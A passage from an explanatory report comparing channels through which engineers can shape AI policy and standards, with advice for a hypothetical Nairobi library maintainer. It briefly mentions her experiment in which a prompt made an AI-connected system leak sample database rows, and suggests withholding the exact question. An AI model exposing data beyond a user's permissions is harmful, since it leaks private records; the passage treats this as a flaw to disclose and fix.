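| IETF | Anyone | The engineer or her employer | From the first draft | Yes, for technical objections | Formal, but many have employers with an interest |
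| NIST Zero Drafts | Anyone with an email account | The engineer or her employer | Before formal standards work | No | Depends on the sender |
| TechCongress | Mostly US citizens, in Washington | A non-profit without corporate money | Before and during law-making | No | Strong during the fellowship |
| UK AI Security Institute | Any nationality for some posts, usually with research experience | British government | Before and after a model's release | No duty stated | Strong while in post |
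| EU AI Office | Normally EU citizens | EU | Mostly enforcement | Managers decide | Strong while in post |
| US Tech Force | Early-career technologists | US government | Running government systems | Managers decide | Weaker for managers on loan |
| Consultations | Usually anyone | The engineer or her employer | Varies, often late | Yes for US regulations, no for requests for ideas | Depends on the sender |
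| California's 2007 review | Testers chosen by the university | State government | After approval, before an election | No, but the official had the power to act and a deadline | Strong |
| Singapore and NIST exercises | Invited or selected testers | Organisers, and often the testers themselves | After models' release | No | Varies |
| Professional bodies | Members | Volunteers and their employers | Any | No | Moderate |

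Engineers often find it hard to take part in policy work while staying independent. Most routes that pay properly require them to leave their jobs and live in a particular city. The routes they can join from home are unpaid, which favours people whose companies let them do policy work during office hours.

### What the Nairobi maintainer could use

The maintainer isn't a US or EU citizen, so TechCongress, Tech Force and, in practice, the EU AI Office are closed to her. The UK institute might consider her despite her nationality, but she would need to move to Britain and compete with published researchers. The job might also leave her no time for the library that made her knowledge useful.

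If the UN asks for written submissions again for its second Dialogue, she could send one, but this is not a promising option. Governments are due to agree on common understandings, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). A rule about database permissions is much too detailed for such a text. She would do better to ask for something governments could agree on, such as travel money for people who maintain open-source software.

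NIST's draft on testing is a better fit. She could email a short example based on her experiment with the leaked sample rows, and suggest that testers report the number of attempts and check the permissions of every connected component. An official could copy both suggestions into a draft without meeting her. NIST would put her email on the public record, so she should leave out the exact question here too.

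Her original proposal belongs at the IETF, as a draft on carrying a user's permissions from the model to the database. She already has working code, nobody there will require an institutional affiliation, and opponents will have to explain what is wrong with the idea. To get the same principle into a standard that European law refers to, she would also need an ally on a national committee, perhaps at the Kenya Bureau of Standards or at a European company that uses her library. The company could pay its own engineer to attend the meetings, and she could read the drafts and tell that engineer what would break. This would take her a few evenings, but she would depend on the company staying interested until the standard is finished.
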